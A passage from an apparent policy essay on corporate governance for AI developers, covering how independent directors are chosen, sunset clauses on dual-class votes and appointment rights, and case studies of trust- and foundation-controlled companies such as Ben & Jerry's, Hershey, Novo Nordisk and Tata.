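Directors from rival camps may treat each other as opponents, and managers may stop speaking frankly in front of them. After Monte dei Paschi's board election, two large groups of directors each had their own candidate for chief executive. The old board's nominee for chair withdrew, and shareholders left the choice to the new board. This division is a real drawback, but it came from a fight for control of the bank, which one or two enhanced-independence directors on a board of twelve can't start. Bebchuk and Hamdani add that harmony has little value when a board is deciding whether to let the controller take the other shareholders' money.

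Strampelli is more concerned that directors who work together for years become friends and start to think alike, whoever elected them. He therefore wants term limits even for directors whom public shareholders can appoint over the controller's objection. Bebchuk and Hamdani think term limits would do harm there, because these directors don't depend on the controller and would lose a reason to please the shareholders who appointed them. Italy's governance code recommends that boards normally stop treating directors as independent after nine years, but it allows exceptions. In 2017, 107 independent directors had served longer than that.

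Leaks are a particular concern at an AI developer, where a director might learn how a new model works or which safety tests it failed. A director nominated by one fund might pass this on to the fund, which could also own part of a competitor. Italian law bars directors from using what they learn in office for their own or anyone else's benefit, and makes them liable for the damage if they do. Delaware's duty of loyalty has much the same effect. A director elected by thousands of shareholders has no single backer to report to. The risk of leaks is therefore a better argument against letting one investor fill a seat alone than against letting all the public shareholders vote on it.

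A single fund might still capture an enhanced-independence seat and use it to demand favours from the controller. But if the public shareholders have 40 votes, a fund with 8 of them needs 13 more for a majority, and other investors have little reason to support a candidate who would damage the company. List voting and cumulative voting offer less protection, because a large holder can win a seat even if most of the other public shareholders dislike its candidate.

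Low turnout makes capture easier. Shareholders outside the controlling groups of Italian companies cast 55.6% of their votes in 2025, according to Sodali. At that rate, only about 22 of the 40 public votes would be cast, and the fund with 8 would need four more for a majority. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Piazza Affari the challenge of building a European market system* reports a higher average turnout of 73% at the 2026 meetings of Italy's largest companies, but that figure includes large shareholders, who almost always vote.

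Index funds have another reason to stay passive. If one pays for research into a company's directors, every competitor that tracks the same index benefits for free. Bebchuk and Hamdani reply that even a passive shareholder might act if a controller took enough from the company, and that this threat should deter some abuse. Israel's experience suggests that this is too optimistic in ordinary years. Assogestioni handles the free-riding better because its members share the cost in proportion to the assets they manage.

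### The jointly chosen director at a start-up

A start-up with venture capital investors often has a board of five, with two directors from the founders, two from the investors, and a fifth whom both sides must accept. Neither side can win a vote without persuading the fifth director or someone from the other side.

In *The Role of Independent Directors in Startup Firms* (2010), Brian Broughman, one of the law professors whose start-up example appears in the *Trados* judgment, compares the fifth director to an arbitrator who stops either side from exploiting the other. His *Independent Directors and Shared Board Control in Venture Finance* (2013) models the bargaining as final-offer arbitration, in which each side makes a proposal and the arbitrator must choose one of them. An unreasonable proposal is likely to lose, so both sides have a reason to moderate their demands.

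In the *Trados* judgment's example, the start-up's investors collect the first $50 million of any sale. Suppose a buyer offers $47 million. If the investors control the board, they can accept the offer and keep all the money. If the founders control it, they can refuse in order to keep their jobs. With a neutral fifth director, the investors might propose a sale that gives the common stockholders $21 million, when they could expect $20 million if the company carried on. The investors would keep $26 million, more than the $25 million they could expect from waiting. Both groups gain from the sale, so the fifth director can support it.

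The model depends on the fifth director being neutral. A venture fund fills board seats at many companies, while most founders have only one company, so a director who wants more seats has a reason to favour the fund. Joseph Prang, a director of Trados, felt that kind of obligation to Sequoia. Because both sides must approve the fifth director, the founders can reject someone with an obvious history like Prang's, but they can't easily tell whether a candidate hopes for future appointments.

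The fifth director's power also tends to be temporary. In *Board Dynamics over the Startup Life Cycle* (2020), Michael Ewens and Nadya Malenko followed start-up boards from the companies' early years. Founders usually controlled the board at first. Founders and investors then tended to share control, with independent directors holding the deciding votes, and investors generally took over as the company raised more money. Independent directors seemed to act mainly as mediators while control was shared, and more as advisers once investors had a majority.

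A jointly chosen director therefore has the deciding vote only when neither side has enough votes to win alone. At SpaceX, where Musk's shares elect the whole board, a director whom Musk and the public shareholders had chosen together could still lose every vote by seven to one. To let that director affect the outcome, SpaceX would have to grant a veto over certain decisions, as Bebchuk and Hamdani recommend for those in which the controller has a conflict of interest.

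### Hiring a firm, or asking a regulator

Stephen Bainbridge and Todd Henderson would let a company hire a firm to act as its board, as it hires a firm to audit its accounts. In *Boards-R-Us* (2014), they argue that such a firm could employ specialists, give them enough time for the work, and protect a reputation across many clients. Part-time directors like Joan Pettit have less expertise, less time and less reputation at stake. An AI developer that hired such a firm might get a team that included a cryptographer, an accountant and someone who knew how to test models for dangerous abilities.

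Delaware's corporate statute requires every director to be a human being. Italy has been more open to directors who are not natural persons. Bauco and colleagues explain that its 2026 reform requires Consob, the securities regulator, to work out how the rules on directors' integrity, expertise and independence should apply to them.

A firm would probably be more competent than many boards, but if shareholders hire it by ordinary vote, a controller can choose and dismiss it. A large firm could afford to lose one client more easily than Pettit could afford to lose her fees. But Musk could offer the firm work at several companies, which is a larger version of the temptation that individual directors face.

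Strampelli would have an association of investors select the independent directors. The idea goes back to Ronald Gilson and Reinier Kraakman, who proposed in 1991 that institutional investors pay for a nonprofit organisation to recruit professional directors and monitor them after their election. Strampelli thinks the Council of Institutional Investors could do this in the United States, as Assogestioni does in Italy. The Council could also help directors assess a complicated deal, which would be useful to two enhanced-independence directors facing a controller with a large staff of bankers and lawyers.

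A regulator could choose directors without any shareholder's permission. The attorneys general who supervised OpenAI's restructuring required a majority of independent directors but let the Foundation pick them. Governments sometimes influence board elections in other ways. Before Pirelli's 2026 election, the company asked shareholders who planned to file lists of candidates to read the conditions that the Italian government had just imposed under its powers over strategic industries.

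Government-appointed directors would be independent of the founders and investors, but not of the government. A government that buys an AI developer's models for its army, or wants to stay ahead of another country, may be in more of a hurry than the developer. The regulator might also find it awkward to punish a company for a decision that the government's appointees had approved.

### Who would choose for an AI developer?

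For conflicted deals, the public shareholders are the natural choice to select independent directors, because they lose money if SpaceX overpays Tesla. An association like Assogestioni could find candidates who know how to value a company or a contract for computing power. A developer could arrange this in its charter without waiting for a new law. SpaceX already uses a class right to protect Musk's five seats, and it could give holders of its Class A shares, other than Musk and his allies, a similar right to fill two seats.

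It is harder to decide who should choose the directors who make safety decisions. Public shareholders may want a profitable model released early, which gives a director who depends on them for re-election a reason to approve the release. People who don't own shares bear much of the risk but can't vote for directors. A trust, a foundation or a public body could choose directors on their behalf, though each has its own ties and gaps in knowledge.

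Whoever chooses the directors will need enough technical knowledge to recognise it in others. Strampelli mentions a criticism of bank boards after the 2008 financial crisis, that strict independence rules had made it hard to find directors who understood banking. AI has a similar problem, because many of the people who understand the most advanced models have worked for the companies that build them. Paul Christiano gained valuable experience at OpenAI, on Anthropic's Trust and at a US government standards centre, but a system that relied on a few dozen people like him would soon run into conflicts of interest.

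Technical experts could draw up a shortlist and someone else could choose from it, as Assogestioni's outside adviser and committee do. Bebchuk and Hamdani mention a version in which the controller must propose twice as many candidates as there are seats. For two safety seats, an expert panel could name four people able to follow a dispute over test results, and the trustees or shareholders could choose the two they thought most likely to stand up to the chief executive.

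The panel's members would also need to be independent. A researcher who holds the developer's stock, or hopes to work there, has a reason to leave its sternest critics off the list. Assogestioni's one-year gap for former fund managers would be too short for someone whose shares in a developer might take several years to sell. The panel would also need funding, and if the developer could cut its budget after an appointment it disliked, members might avoid making another.

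## When do appointment rights end, and does ending them help?

A company can also make its board more independent with a sunset, a clause that ends a special voting or appointment right at a set date, ownership level or event. The main argument for sunsets is that founders with extra votes seem to add value to young companies and reduce it at older ones. But researchers disagree about whether companies gain when those votes end, and nearly all of their evidence concerns founders. Much of that evidence doesn't apply to a trust, which may have no stake to sell and can keep replacing its members.

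### Dates, ownership levels and events

The simplest kind of sunset ends extra voting rights on a fixed date. When the software company Workday listed in 2012, it set its founders' extra votes to expire after twenty years. *The Problem of Sunsets* (Fisch and Solomon, 2019) reports that other companies have chosen periods as short as three years, and that seven or ten years is most common. When the period ends, every high-vote share becomes an ordinary one. A founder with 10 of a company's 100 shares, and ten votes for each, would drop from about 53% of the votes to 10%.

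Other sunsets depend on how much the founders still own. Yelp, the review website, listed in 2012 with a seven-year limit, but its high-vote shares would also convert if they fell below 10% of all its shares. They converted in September 2016, more than two years before the limit would have expired. Companies have set this threshold from 5% to 25%, and about half use 10%.

An event can also trigger a sunset, such as the founder's death, incapacity or departure, or the transfer of high-vote shares to someone else. The media companies CBS and Viacom had no such sunset. Their controller, Sumner Redstone, was 95 when Fisch and Solomon wrote, and reportedly could no longer speak coherently. Both boards fought costly battles with his daughter, who was trying to use his votes. Facebook's charter let Mark Zuckerberg leave his high-vote shares to his heirs, who may not share his talent for running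 the company.

Fisch and Solomon report how often each trigger appeared in Andrew Winden's 2018 study of 139 companies with high-vote shares. Some companies used more than one trigger.

| Trigger | Example | Share of companies |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Twenty years after listing, at Workday | 18% |
| Ownership level | High-vote shares below 10% of all shares, at Yelp | 35% |
| Founder's death, incapacity or departure | The founder stops being chief executive | 35% |

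Sunsets have probably become more common since. *Dual Class* (2025), a post on TheCorporateCounsel.net, summarises a Minerva Analytics review of 259 such companies in the United States. Almost four-fifths had some kind of sunset, though usually not on the terms investors prefer.

### A percentage of what?

Investors' guaranteed board seats often end through a phase-down, a schedule that reduces an appointer's seats in steps, usually as its stake shrinks. For example, an agreement signed at a stock market listing might let an investor name three of nine directors while it owns at least 30% of the company, two while it owns at least 20%, and one while it owns at least 10%. Below 10%, it would have no guaranteed seat.

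A schedule like this has to specify what the percentage measures. Suppose an investor holds 30 million of a company's 100 million shares and loses a seat if its holding falls below 25%. The company then sells 50 million new shares to other people. The investor's 30 million shares are now 20% of the total, so it loses the seat without having sold any.

If the agreement compares the investor's holding with the 30 million shares it started with, the investor is still at 100% and keeps the seat. It could sell 22 million shares and still keep the seat, because the remaining 8 million are 27% of its original holding.

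| | Shares held | Share of the company | Share of the original holding |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the listing | 30 million | 30% | 100% |
| After the company issues 50 million shares | 30 million | 20% | 100% |
| After the investor sells 22 million shares | 8 million | 5% | 27% |

An investor's right to appoint a director may end when its stake falls below a set share of the company or a set fraction of its original holding. The choice matters a lot at AI developers because they keep raising money to pay for computing power. If the threshold is a share of the company, an investor could lose its seat in any fundraising round. An investor close to the threshold then has a reason to oppose a round that the company needs, and its nominees on the board vote on whether to go ahead. Managers who find a nominee troublesome also have a reason to issue more shares than they need. A threshold based on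 the original holding avoids both problems, but the investor can keep a seat long after it has sold most of its stake.

Seven years after Pinterest's 2019 listing, a founder loses the extra votes only if they hold less than half of what they held at the listing. Fisch and Solomon cite a calculation that two of the founders could still have half the votes with about 4.76% of the equity. Their shares carry 20 votes each, so 4.76 of every 100 shares have about 95 votes, as many as the other 95 shares, which carry one vote each.

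### Contracts that outlast the votes

An appointer may still hold rights by contract after a sunset clause in the company's charter takes effect. Rauterberg (2021), in *The Separation of Voting and Control*, found shareholder agreements at 15% of newly public companies. Rauterberg explains in *Separating Voting and Control* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2020) that shareholders can give up by contract rights that a charter could not take from them, and that they use such contracts to reallocate many kinds of control.

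A fund with 20% of the votes might promise to support a founder's candidates in every election. If the founder has another 35%, together they hold 55% of the votes and can elect the whole board. If a sunset clause later cut the founder's share to 10%, the fund's share would rise to about 28%, because there would be fewer votes in total. The two would lose their majority, but the fund would still have to support the founder's candidates, who would start every election with about 38% of the votes.

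### When a company stops being controlled

A sunset can end a company's controlled status and its exemption from the exchanges' rules on independence from management in a single day. The NYSE immediately requires at least one independent director on the nominating committee and one on the compensation committee. Independent directors must make up a majority of each committee within 90 days. Within a year, they must fill both committees and hold a majority of the board's seats. Nasdaq's timetable is much the same. The audit committee gets no extra time because it was never exempt.

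These rules don't force the former controller's nominees to leave. Suppose a fund with 55% of the votes named six of a company's nine directors, and five of the six have no ties to the company or its managers. The fund then sells shares and falls to 45%. The company already has a majority of directors who pass the exchange's test, so it may only need to rearrange its committees. Joan Pettit, the invented director whom a fund appointed, would count towards the majority too.

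An investor's nominee may also stay on the board after the investor loses its guaranteed seat. A Delaware director normally serves until stockholders elect a successor, unless the director resigns or stockholders remove them first. An agreement can require a nominee to offer to resign when the investor's stake falls. If it doesn't, the nominee can finish the term, and the board can nominate the same person again. A nominee who stays may become more independent of the investor, because other shareholders' votes now affect whether they keep the seat.

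However, ending one appointer's rights can give another more power. Suppose a founder with 60% of the general vote fills three seats on a board of five, and a contract reserves the other two for a venture capital fund. When the fund's rights end, those two seats go to the general vote, and the founder can fill all five. Phasing down investors' appointment rights without a sunset on the founder's control could therefore leave the board less independent.

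### Do extra votes become more harmful with age?

The case for ending founders' control after a while comes mainly from Bebchuk and Kastiel (2017), in *The Untenable Case for Perpetual Dual-Class Stock*. They argue that the benefits of a dual-class structure, in which some shares carry more votes than others, tend to shrink over time while its costs grow. At first, a founder may understand the business far better than investors do and need protection from their impatience. Ten years later, the original plan may have succeeded or failed, and the company may need someone with different skills.

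Founders tend to sell shares while keeping most of their votes. A founder who owns 30% of a company loses 30 cents for every dollar it wastes. With 5%, the founder loses only 5 cents, and has more reason to let the company overpay a relative or buy a business the founder likes.

Such a founder also has little reason to give up control voluntarily. If equal voting would raise the value of a $10 billion company by $1 billion, a founder who owns 5% would gain $50 million, and might well value control more than that.

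Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste (2022), in *The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation*, tested this argument on 695 American companies that listed with dual-class shares between 1980 and 2019. They matched 563 of these companies with a similar single-class company. The two companies in each pair were in the same industry and had listed within two years of each other, and neither had more than twice the other's assets. If several companies met these criteria, they chose the one with the closest profitability.

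At the end of their listing year, the dual-class companies had an average Tobin's q (market value divided by the book value of assets) of 3.20, compared with 2.81 for their matches. The premium disappeared after about five years, and from around the seventh year the dual-class companies were valued lower than their matches relative to their assets. After the researchers adjusted for other differences, the eventual discount was about 0.2, or $200 million for a company with $1 billion of assets.

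Founders seem to explain much of the early premium. The premium was concentrated at companies with a founder aged 49 or under in a senior position, and those companies also lost value especially fast later. Eight years after listing, the average gap between insiders' share of the votes and their share of the equity had grown from about 15 percentage points to 23. At companies where this gap had widened, q fell by about 0.5 relative to single-class companies. At companies where it hadn't, the relative fall was about 0.2, which could have been due to chance.

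This fits Bebchuk and Kastiel's account well, but Cremers and colleagues acknowledge another explanation. Investors may want shares in certain companies so much that the founders can insist on extra votes. When the excitement fades, the price falls, whatever the voting structure. This doesn't easily explain why the companies with a widening gap did worst, though both explanations could be partly right. In simple averages for the whole sample, dual-class companies were worth less than single-class ones at every age. The early premium appears only when the researchers match similar companies or adjust for differences such as size and industry.

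Only 124 of the 695 companies voluntarily moved to one vote per share within nine years, and the rate of these changes peaked four to six years after listing. Cremers and colleagues conclude that a time-based sunset should wait at least seven years. Even that might be too soon, since in two of their three extra tests the discount appeared only after nine years.

### Do companies with sunsets do better?

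In 2018 Robert Jackson, a member of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), compared dual-class companies whose extra votes had an expiry rule, or sunset, with those whose extra votes could last forever. The SEC's *Data Appendix to "The Case Against Corporate Royalty"* covers 71 companies with sunsets and 86 without, all of which listed between 2001 and 2016. The two groups showed no clear difference in value during the first two years. From the third year, companies without sunsets had a Tobin's q, a measure of company value, about 0.66 lower after adjustments for size, industry, profits and other factors. That is a 37% discount from the q of 1.78 at the typical company with a sunset.

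Jackson's comparison found a very large effect, but the clause had hardly ever been used. By 2018, the Council of Institutional Investors knew of only three companies whose extra votes had ended on a set date. The comparison therefore can't show that expiry itself made companies more valuable. Investors may have liked the prospect of expiry, or founders who accept a limit may be better at running companies. The result also depends heavily on which differences the model accounts for, since the gap more than nine years after listing was about half as large without the adjustments. Jackson called the analysis preliminary.

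*Riding off into the Sunset* tries to account for the fact that companies choose their own clauses by using founders' cultural traits and the company's choice of Silicon Valley law firm to predict which companies adopt a sunset. A lawyer's habits may affect the wording of a charter without affecting how well the business does. Companies with sunsets outperformed both single-class companies and those with permanent extra votes, especially if the sunset applied when the founder became incapacitated. Hong Kong has required that kind of sunset since it began listing companies with extra votes in 2018, so the rule should apply to MiniMax.

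The method would fail if the best companies tended to hire particular law firms, which is quite possible. The study also found that sunsets gave executives less incentive to take risks, and that the quality of their companies' innovations fell. At an AI developer, shareholders might regret these effects more than the public would, since some of the risks fall on people who own no shares.

### What happens when the votes actually end?

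*The Dynamic Trade-Off of Dual-Class Shares* (Kim, Levit and Michaely, 2026) has the most direct evidence because it follows companies that changed their voting structure. Using records from 1971 to 2022, it identifies about 230 American companies that adopted dual-class shares after listing and about 350 that abandoned them. It compares each company with others that started with the same structure and kept it. The two groups' values moved in parallel before the change, which makes it more likely that the change caused any later difference between them.

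When all shares carry equal votes, a founder could spend five years building something useful only to the company, and shareholders could then dismiss the founder and keep the results. A founder who expects this may put in less effort from the start. Giving the founder extra votes removes this danger, but it also lets the founder take more from the company as time passes.

Companies that adopted dual-class shares saw their Tobin's q rise by about 0.21 in the first year. Most of that gain lasted five years, but it was all gone by the tenth. Their patents also attracted more citations, and this increase persisted. Kim and colleagues treat it as a sign of founders' effort. When companies abandoned dual-class shares, their value fell at first and then recovered, but their patents became less influential.

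This seems to contradict two smaller pieces of evidence. The SEC's data appendix found a median rise of 0.19 in q when 14 companies ended their extra votes, and Cremers and colleagues found an average rise of 0.14. But those figures only compare each company with itself a year or two earlier, so a rising stock market could produce the same result. Kim and colleagues' comparison with other dual-class companies is more convincing. Age mattered in their results too, with share prices responding about five percentage points better to an announced move to equal voting at companies that had been public for more than 12 years than at younger ones.

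The end of extra votes had no discernible effect on value at companies with sunsets. Kim and colleagues suggest that these founders had never worked as hard, because they knew their control was temporary, so their effort had less room to fall when it ended. But investors would also have known about the sunset and could have adjusted the share price years earlier. If they did, the lack of a reaction doesn't show whether the sunset was good or bad.

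The effects on company value were concentrated in industries where workers and equipment are hard to use elsewhere. AI researchers and computer chips can move between developers fairly easily, so extra votes may encourage AI founders less than they encouraged other founders in the study. Patents are also a poor measure of safety work, which a developer may publish freely or keep secret.

Adams and Ferreira (2026), in *The Governance of Dual-Class Firms*, reviewed the research on dual-class shares and concluded that it still doesn't establish whether they raise or lower a company's value. They had reached much the same conclusion in 2008. Meanwhile, by their count, unequal voting rights have become more common among newly listed American companies. About 35% of them had such rights in 2025, compared with about 10% in 2000.

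### The argument over fixed dates

Bebchuk and Kastiel would end extra votes after a fixed period, such as ten or fifteen years, unless shareholders with no ties to the controller agreed to extend them. In 2018, the Council of Institutional Investors asked the stock exchanges to require a seven-year limit, which could also be extended. A fixed date is easy to enforce, and the founder can't postpone it by keeping a few more shares.

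Fisch and Solomon object that a fixed end date has little to do with whether a particular founder should stay in control. Workday's founders were 71 and 46 when it listed, and would be 91 and 66 when their extra votes expired 20 years later. Even seven years is too long to wait if a founder's plan is bad, and shareholders may lose the leadership of a founder with a good plan just as a long project starts to succeed.

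A founder whose control is about to end also has a reason to exploit it. In the last year of control, the founder could sell the company on terms that include a good job with the buyer, or pass a promising project to another business they own. Fisch and Solomon worry that this temptation grows as the end date approaches. A phase-down would probably reduce it, because the founder would lose less control at once.

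They don't think a vote to extend the founder's control solves the problem. Shareholders who refuse an extension gain control of the company, so they have a conflict of interest too. And if they couldn't judge the founder's long-term plan at the listing, they may not be able to judge it later. These objections have some force, but the shareholders would have ten years of results to judge by, and would lose money if they got rid of a good founder.

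Fisch and Solomon prefer sunsets tied to a drop in the founder's stake, a transfer of the shares, or the founder's departure, but they don't want regulators to make any sunset compulsory. These triggers are closer to the reasons for giving a founder extra votes. A founder can avoid an ownership trigger only by keeping a large stake, which also gives them a reason to run the company well. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Sunset Clauses Can Soften the Negative Effects of Tenure-Based Shareholder Voting* (2025) makes a similar case for loyalty shares, which give extra votes to long-term holders.

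Appointment rights that end when a founder leaves could end sooner than rights with a typical fixed expiry date. In *CEO Turnover at Dual-Class Firms*, Aran, Broughman and Pollman (2025) found that the median chief executive of a venture-backed American company stayed for 5.6 years after the listing at dual-class companies and 4.4 years at similar single-class ones. Adams and Ferreira, using a broader sample, found no evidence that chief executives of dual-class companies stay longer. But these figures cover companies with and without sunsets, and a founder who would lose control by resigning has a good reason to stay.

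Any sunset is also weaker if the controller can postpone it. Founders with a majority of the votes may be able to change the charter before the sunset date, unless the charter requires a separate vote of the other shareholders. In a case about the advertising technology company Trade Desk, the Delaware Court of Chancery upheld an extension under the business judgment rule. It found that independent directors and public shareholders had both approved the extension, as the courts then expected for a controller's deals. Since Senate Bill 21, approval by one of the two might be enough.

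*Extending Dual Class Stock*, also by Fisch and Solomon, argues that neither this procedure nor a fairness trial is a practical way to judge an extension. They propose that a company write the conditions for extending a sunset into its charter when it lists, so that investors know how firm the date is before they buy shares.

### Should a trust's rights expire?

Bebchuk and Kastiel's argument depends on founders keeping their votes while their insight fades and their financial stake shrinks. Neither change happens to Anthropic's Trust, which has no financial stake and can replace a trustee whose knowledge is out of date. If appointment rights ended whenever the holder's ownership was below a set level, any level above zero would have ended the Trust's rights on the first day.

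The OpenAI Foundation does own a large stake, but an ownership trigger would create a different problem there. The Foundation had 26% of the company's shares in October 2025. If its right to appoint directors ended below 20%, the company could end that right by issuing just over 30 new shares for every 100 that existed then, provided the Foundation bought none of them. The Foundation would lose the right because the company needed to raise money for computing power, even if the reasons for the right were as strong as ever.

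The reasons for letting a trust appoint directors may get stronger over time. A founder's protection from shareholders is probably most useful when a company is young, but a trust's power to replace directors who ignore a danger may matter most when the company's models are most capable, which could be many years after it goes public. Anthropic phased in the Trust's seats as the company grew. Setting an end date for those seats would mean assuming that by then the danger will have passed or someone else will be dealing with it.

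Kim and colleagues offer limited support for lasting control of this kind. In their model, permanent control makes more sense when its value to the controller is nearly as large as the shareholders' loss. They give a founder with altruistic preferences as an example. Trustees who delay an AI model for the public's sake might fit that description. But Kim and colleagues also assume that control makes a founder work harder on the business, and that isn't the trustees' role.

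A trust can still get worse with age. Its members may become friendly with the managers, fall behind the technology or leave places empty for months, and shareholders can't vote them out in an ordinary election. A fixed end date would remove the rights of good and bad trusts alike, so triggers tied to specific failures could be more precise. For example, if a trust had fewer than three members for six months, or left a board seat vacant for a year, an outside body could make the missing appointment while the trust kept its other rights.

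The effect of ending a trust's rights also depends on who gets its seats. A sunset on a founder's shares passes power to the other shareholders, but a sunset on a trust's rights could pass it to a founder who still holds most of the general vote and whom the trust was meant to check. A chief executive who disagreed with the trustees in the ninth year of a ten-year term would only have to wait for the trust's rights to expire.

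## What happens at other companies whose boards are chosen by trusts or foundations?

Trusts and foundations have controlled ordinary businesses for more than a century, and many of those businesses have done well. But most of these controllers depend on the company's dividends for income, so they want it to make money. Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream maker, is the best-known older company whose directors had a mission that could cost its investors money. Those directors were defeated in the main dispute they started and then lost their board seats.

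### Ben & Jerry's

When the conglomerate Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed that the company would keep a board Unilever couldn't control. Unilever filled two of the eleven seats. The existing directors took the other nine and chose their own successors, and only a majority of that group could have one of its members removed.

Fried and Reiter explain that, under the contracts, Unilever appointed the chief executive and had the main responsibility for finance and operations. The board had the main responsibility for the company's social mission and brand integrity, and could stop the chief executive from licensing the trademark in a way that damaged the brand. A licence for a foreign manufacturer could fall under either side's powers.

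For two decades the board and Unilever settled their disputes in private. The board says it persuaded Unilever in 2008 not to close a factory in Waterbury, Vermont, a closure that would have devastated the local economy. If that is accurate, the arrangement could work as its designers intended.

In July 2021 the board, chaired by Anuradha Mittal, decided that Ben & Jerry's should stop selling ice cream in what the company called the Occupied Palestinian Territory. It would not renew the licence of its Israeli manufacturer, Avi Zinger, after 2022. Israeli law barred Zinger from selling in Israel while refusing to sell in the territory, so in practice the decision probably meant leaving Israel altogether. Against the board's wishes, the chief executive of Ben & Jerry's, whom Unilever had appointed, added a promise to the announcement that the company would stay in Israel "through a different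 arrangement". The board then told NBC that the announcement did not reflect its position.

At least six American states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever's securities, and Zinger sued. In June 2022 Unilever settled with him by permanently handing over the rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories under its Hebrew and Arabic names. He had previously held a temporary licence, which the directors had tried to end.

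The directors sued Unilever and won some concessions in a settlement that December. Unilever promised $5 million to human rights groups chosen by Mittal, subject to Unilever's reasonable consent, and later agreed to spend $2 million a year for at least ten years on almonds from Palestinian farmers. In 2024 the board sued again, alleging that Unilever had blocked donations and silenced statements about Israel. Unilever denied the claims, and an arbitrator had already found that it reasonably rejected Mittal's first choice of recipients.

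Unilever finished separating its ice cream brands into a new listed company, Magnum, in December 2025. Magnum changed the Ben & Jerry's bylaws to impose a nine-year term limit that counted past service, which disqualified Mittal and two colleagues. It also required directors to sign its code of conduct. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign it, leaving only the owner's two appointees on the board. Magnum said it would name a new independent chair, who would then choose the other independent directors. In January 2026 the former directors asked a court to let them challenge the changes.

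The owner has prevailed so far, both in Israel and in the dispute over who sits on the board. The directors' right to choose their successors did not help them once Magnum claimed the power to decide who was eligible to serve. A trust that appoints directors at an AI developer would face the same risk if someone else could change the qualifications for directors.

### Hershey

Milton Hershey, the chocolate maker, gave almost all his wealth to a trust for an orphans' boarding school. In 2002 the trust owned about 32% of the Hershey Company's shares but had 77% of the votes, enough to elect the whole board. The trustees choose their own successors.

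The trust also had 57% of its money in Hershey stock, so a bad year for chocolate could hurt the school. In July 2002 news broke that the trustees planned to sell the controlling stake and spread the money across other investments. Pennsylvania's attorney general, Mike Fisher, who supervised charities and was running for governor, sued to stop them because he feared a buyer would close local plants. According to Philanthropy Roundtable's *Milton Hershey's Trust*, which is highly critical of him, he argued that "the public is the ultimate beneficiary of all charitable trusts". He won a preliminary injunction, and the trustees abandoned the sale in September.

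Klick and Sitkoff (2008), in *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control*, used Hershey's share price to estimate what the blocked sale cost shareholders. The shares jumped from $62.50 to $78.30 on news of the planned sale and dropped to $65 when the trustees gave up. To exclude any movement caused by the wider market, Klick and Sitkoff estimated how the shares would normally have behaved and counted only the difference. By this measure, the plan raised the company's value by over 25% and the cancellation cut it by nearly 12%. They put shareholders' loss at about $2.7 billion, including $850 million for the trust.

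Klick and Sitkoff conclude that the trustees had supervised the company poorly, since good supervision would already have pushed the share price up. That seems too strong, because a rival chocolate maker might have paid extra for the savings from combining factories or sales teams, which the trustees couldn't have produced however well they ran Hershey. Klick and Sitkoff reply that the trust gave up money by not selling, whatever the reason for the higher price. This is a good argument for selling, but it doesn't show that a trust makes a bad controller. Hansmann and Thomsen (2018), in *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms*, add that Hershey's shares outperformed both its industry and the Dow Jones index over the four years around the episode.

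There is better evidence that a company can become too cautious when a charity depends on its dividends. After the Second World War, Hershey's managers rationed chocolate and built silos to store cocoa beans when they could have expanded to meet demand. Such caution would not necessarily make an AI developer safer. Hershey's managers were protecting the school's income, and the same motive could lead a foundation to oppose a costly safety measure.

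Fisher's role is also relevant to OpenAI, whose nonprofit answers to two attorneys general. His office had reportedly urged the trustees to diversify only months before he sued. An elected official with the power to stop trustees from neglecting their mission can also use it to stop them from pursuing that mission when voters object.

### Novo Nordisk

The Novo Nordisk Foundation controls Novo Nordisk, the Danish company that makes the diabetes and obesity drugs Ozempic and Wegovy. It owns a little over a quarter of the shares but has about 77% of the votes, so it chooses all the directors whom shareholders elect. Employees elect the rest of the board. Fried and Reiter list the foundation's purposes as providing a stable basis for the business, supporting medical research and diabetes hospitals, and giving to other scientific and social causes.

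In 2025 Novo Nordisk was losing market share in the United States to Eli Lilly, and its stock price had fallen sharply. It replaced its chief executive that summer. In October the chair, Helge Lund, and six other directors announced that they would leave because they couldn't agree with the foundation about the board's future. Lund said the board had wanted to add a few new skills while keeping some continuity, and that the foundation had wanted more extensive changes. The foundation's chair, Lars Rebien Sørensen, said the board had been too slow to recognise how the American market was changing. In November shareholders elected Sørensen, a former chief executive of the company, to chair its board as well.

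The foundation prevailed within weeks. Investors who worry that a foundation will tolerate poor results might find this reassuring, because the foundation acted when the company was struggling. But the other shareholders couldn't have stopped it, even though they owned most of the company. The directors who left had no business ties to the foundation that would normally count as a conflict of interest, but their independence didn't protect them once they disagreed with it.

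### Tata

Charitable trusts own about two-thirds of Tata Sons, the holding company of Tata, an Indian group whose businesses include steel, cars and software. The most recent conflict at Tata was among the trustees. Tata Sons' articles of association let the main trusts nominate a third of the directors. Some decisions need the support of a majority of those nominees, so the trusts can block them even if the rest of the board is in favour.

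The first big dispute was over Cyrus Mistry, the chair of Tata Sons, whom the board removed in 2016. His family owned about 18% of the company, and he complained that the trusts had interfered in its management. India's Supreme Court upheld the removal in 2021.

In September 2025 the trustees split over whether Vijay Singh, one of their nominees, should stay on the Tata Sons board. Four trustees opposed him, while Noel Tata, who chaired the trusts, and Venu Srinivasan supported him. Singh resigned from the board. The four then proposed Mehli Mistry, who was one of them, and the other two blocked him. One reported grievance was that the nominees told their fellow trustees too little about what happened at Tata Sons.

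Weeks later Noel Tata, Srinivasan and Singh, who was still a trustee, refused to renew Mehli Mistry's own term at the trusts, and he left. The chair's side won this part of the dispute by deciding who could remain a trustee, regardless of either nominee's merits. Anthropic's trustees face the same risk every year because they too need their colleagues' votes to stay.

### How foundations do in Denmark

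Four companies can show what might go wrong, but they are too few to show how often it does. Denmark has enough foundation-owned companies to give a better idea of how often. Foundations control a quarter of its 100 largest corporations, including the brewer Carlsberg and the shipping company Maersk, and the companies they control make up 70% of the value of the Danish stock market.

Hansmann and Thomsen report that companies owned by these foundations are about as profitable as others in Denmark, even though the foundations' directors have little incentive to be good owners. The directors usually choose one another, receive about $13,000 a year on average and have no stock options. A regulator can remove them only for gross violations, which do not include running a company badly. Hansmann and Thomsen caution that foreign buyers often acquire the most successful ordinary companies, which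 then disappear from the comparison, and that small foundation-owned companies tend to do worse than their peers.

Studies disagree about whether foundation-owned companies perform better financially. A study by Thomsen, which Sasin's *Foundation Ownership and Firm Performance* summarises, found that, among 318 listed companies, those with foundation owners were more profitable between 2000 and 2020. *Foundation Owned Firms in Germany* found that foundation-owned firms performed somewhat worse financially than similar family firms.

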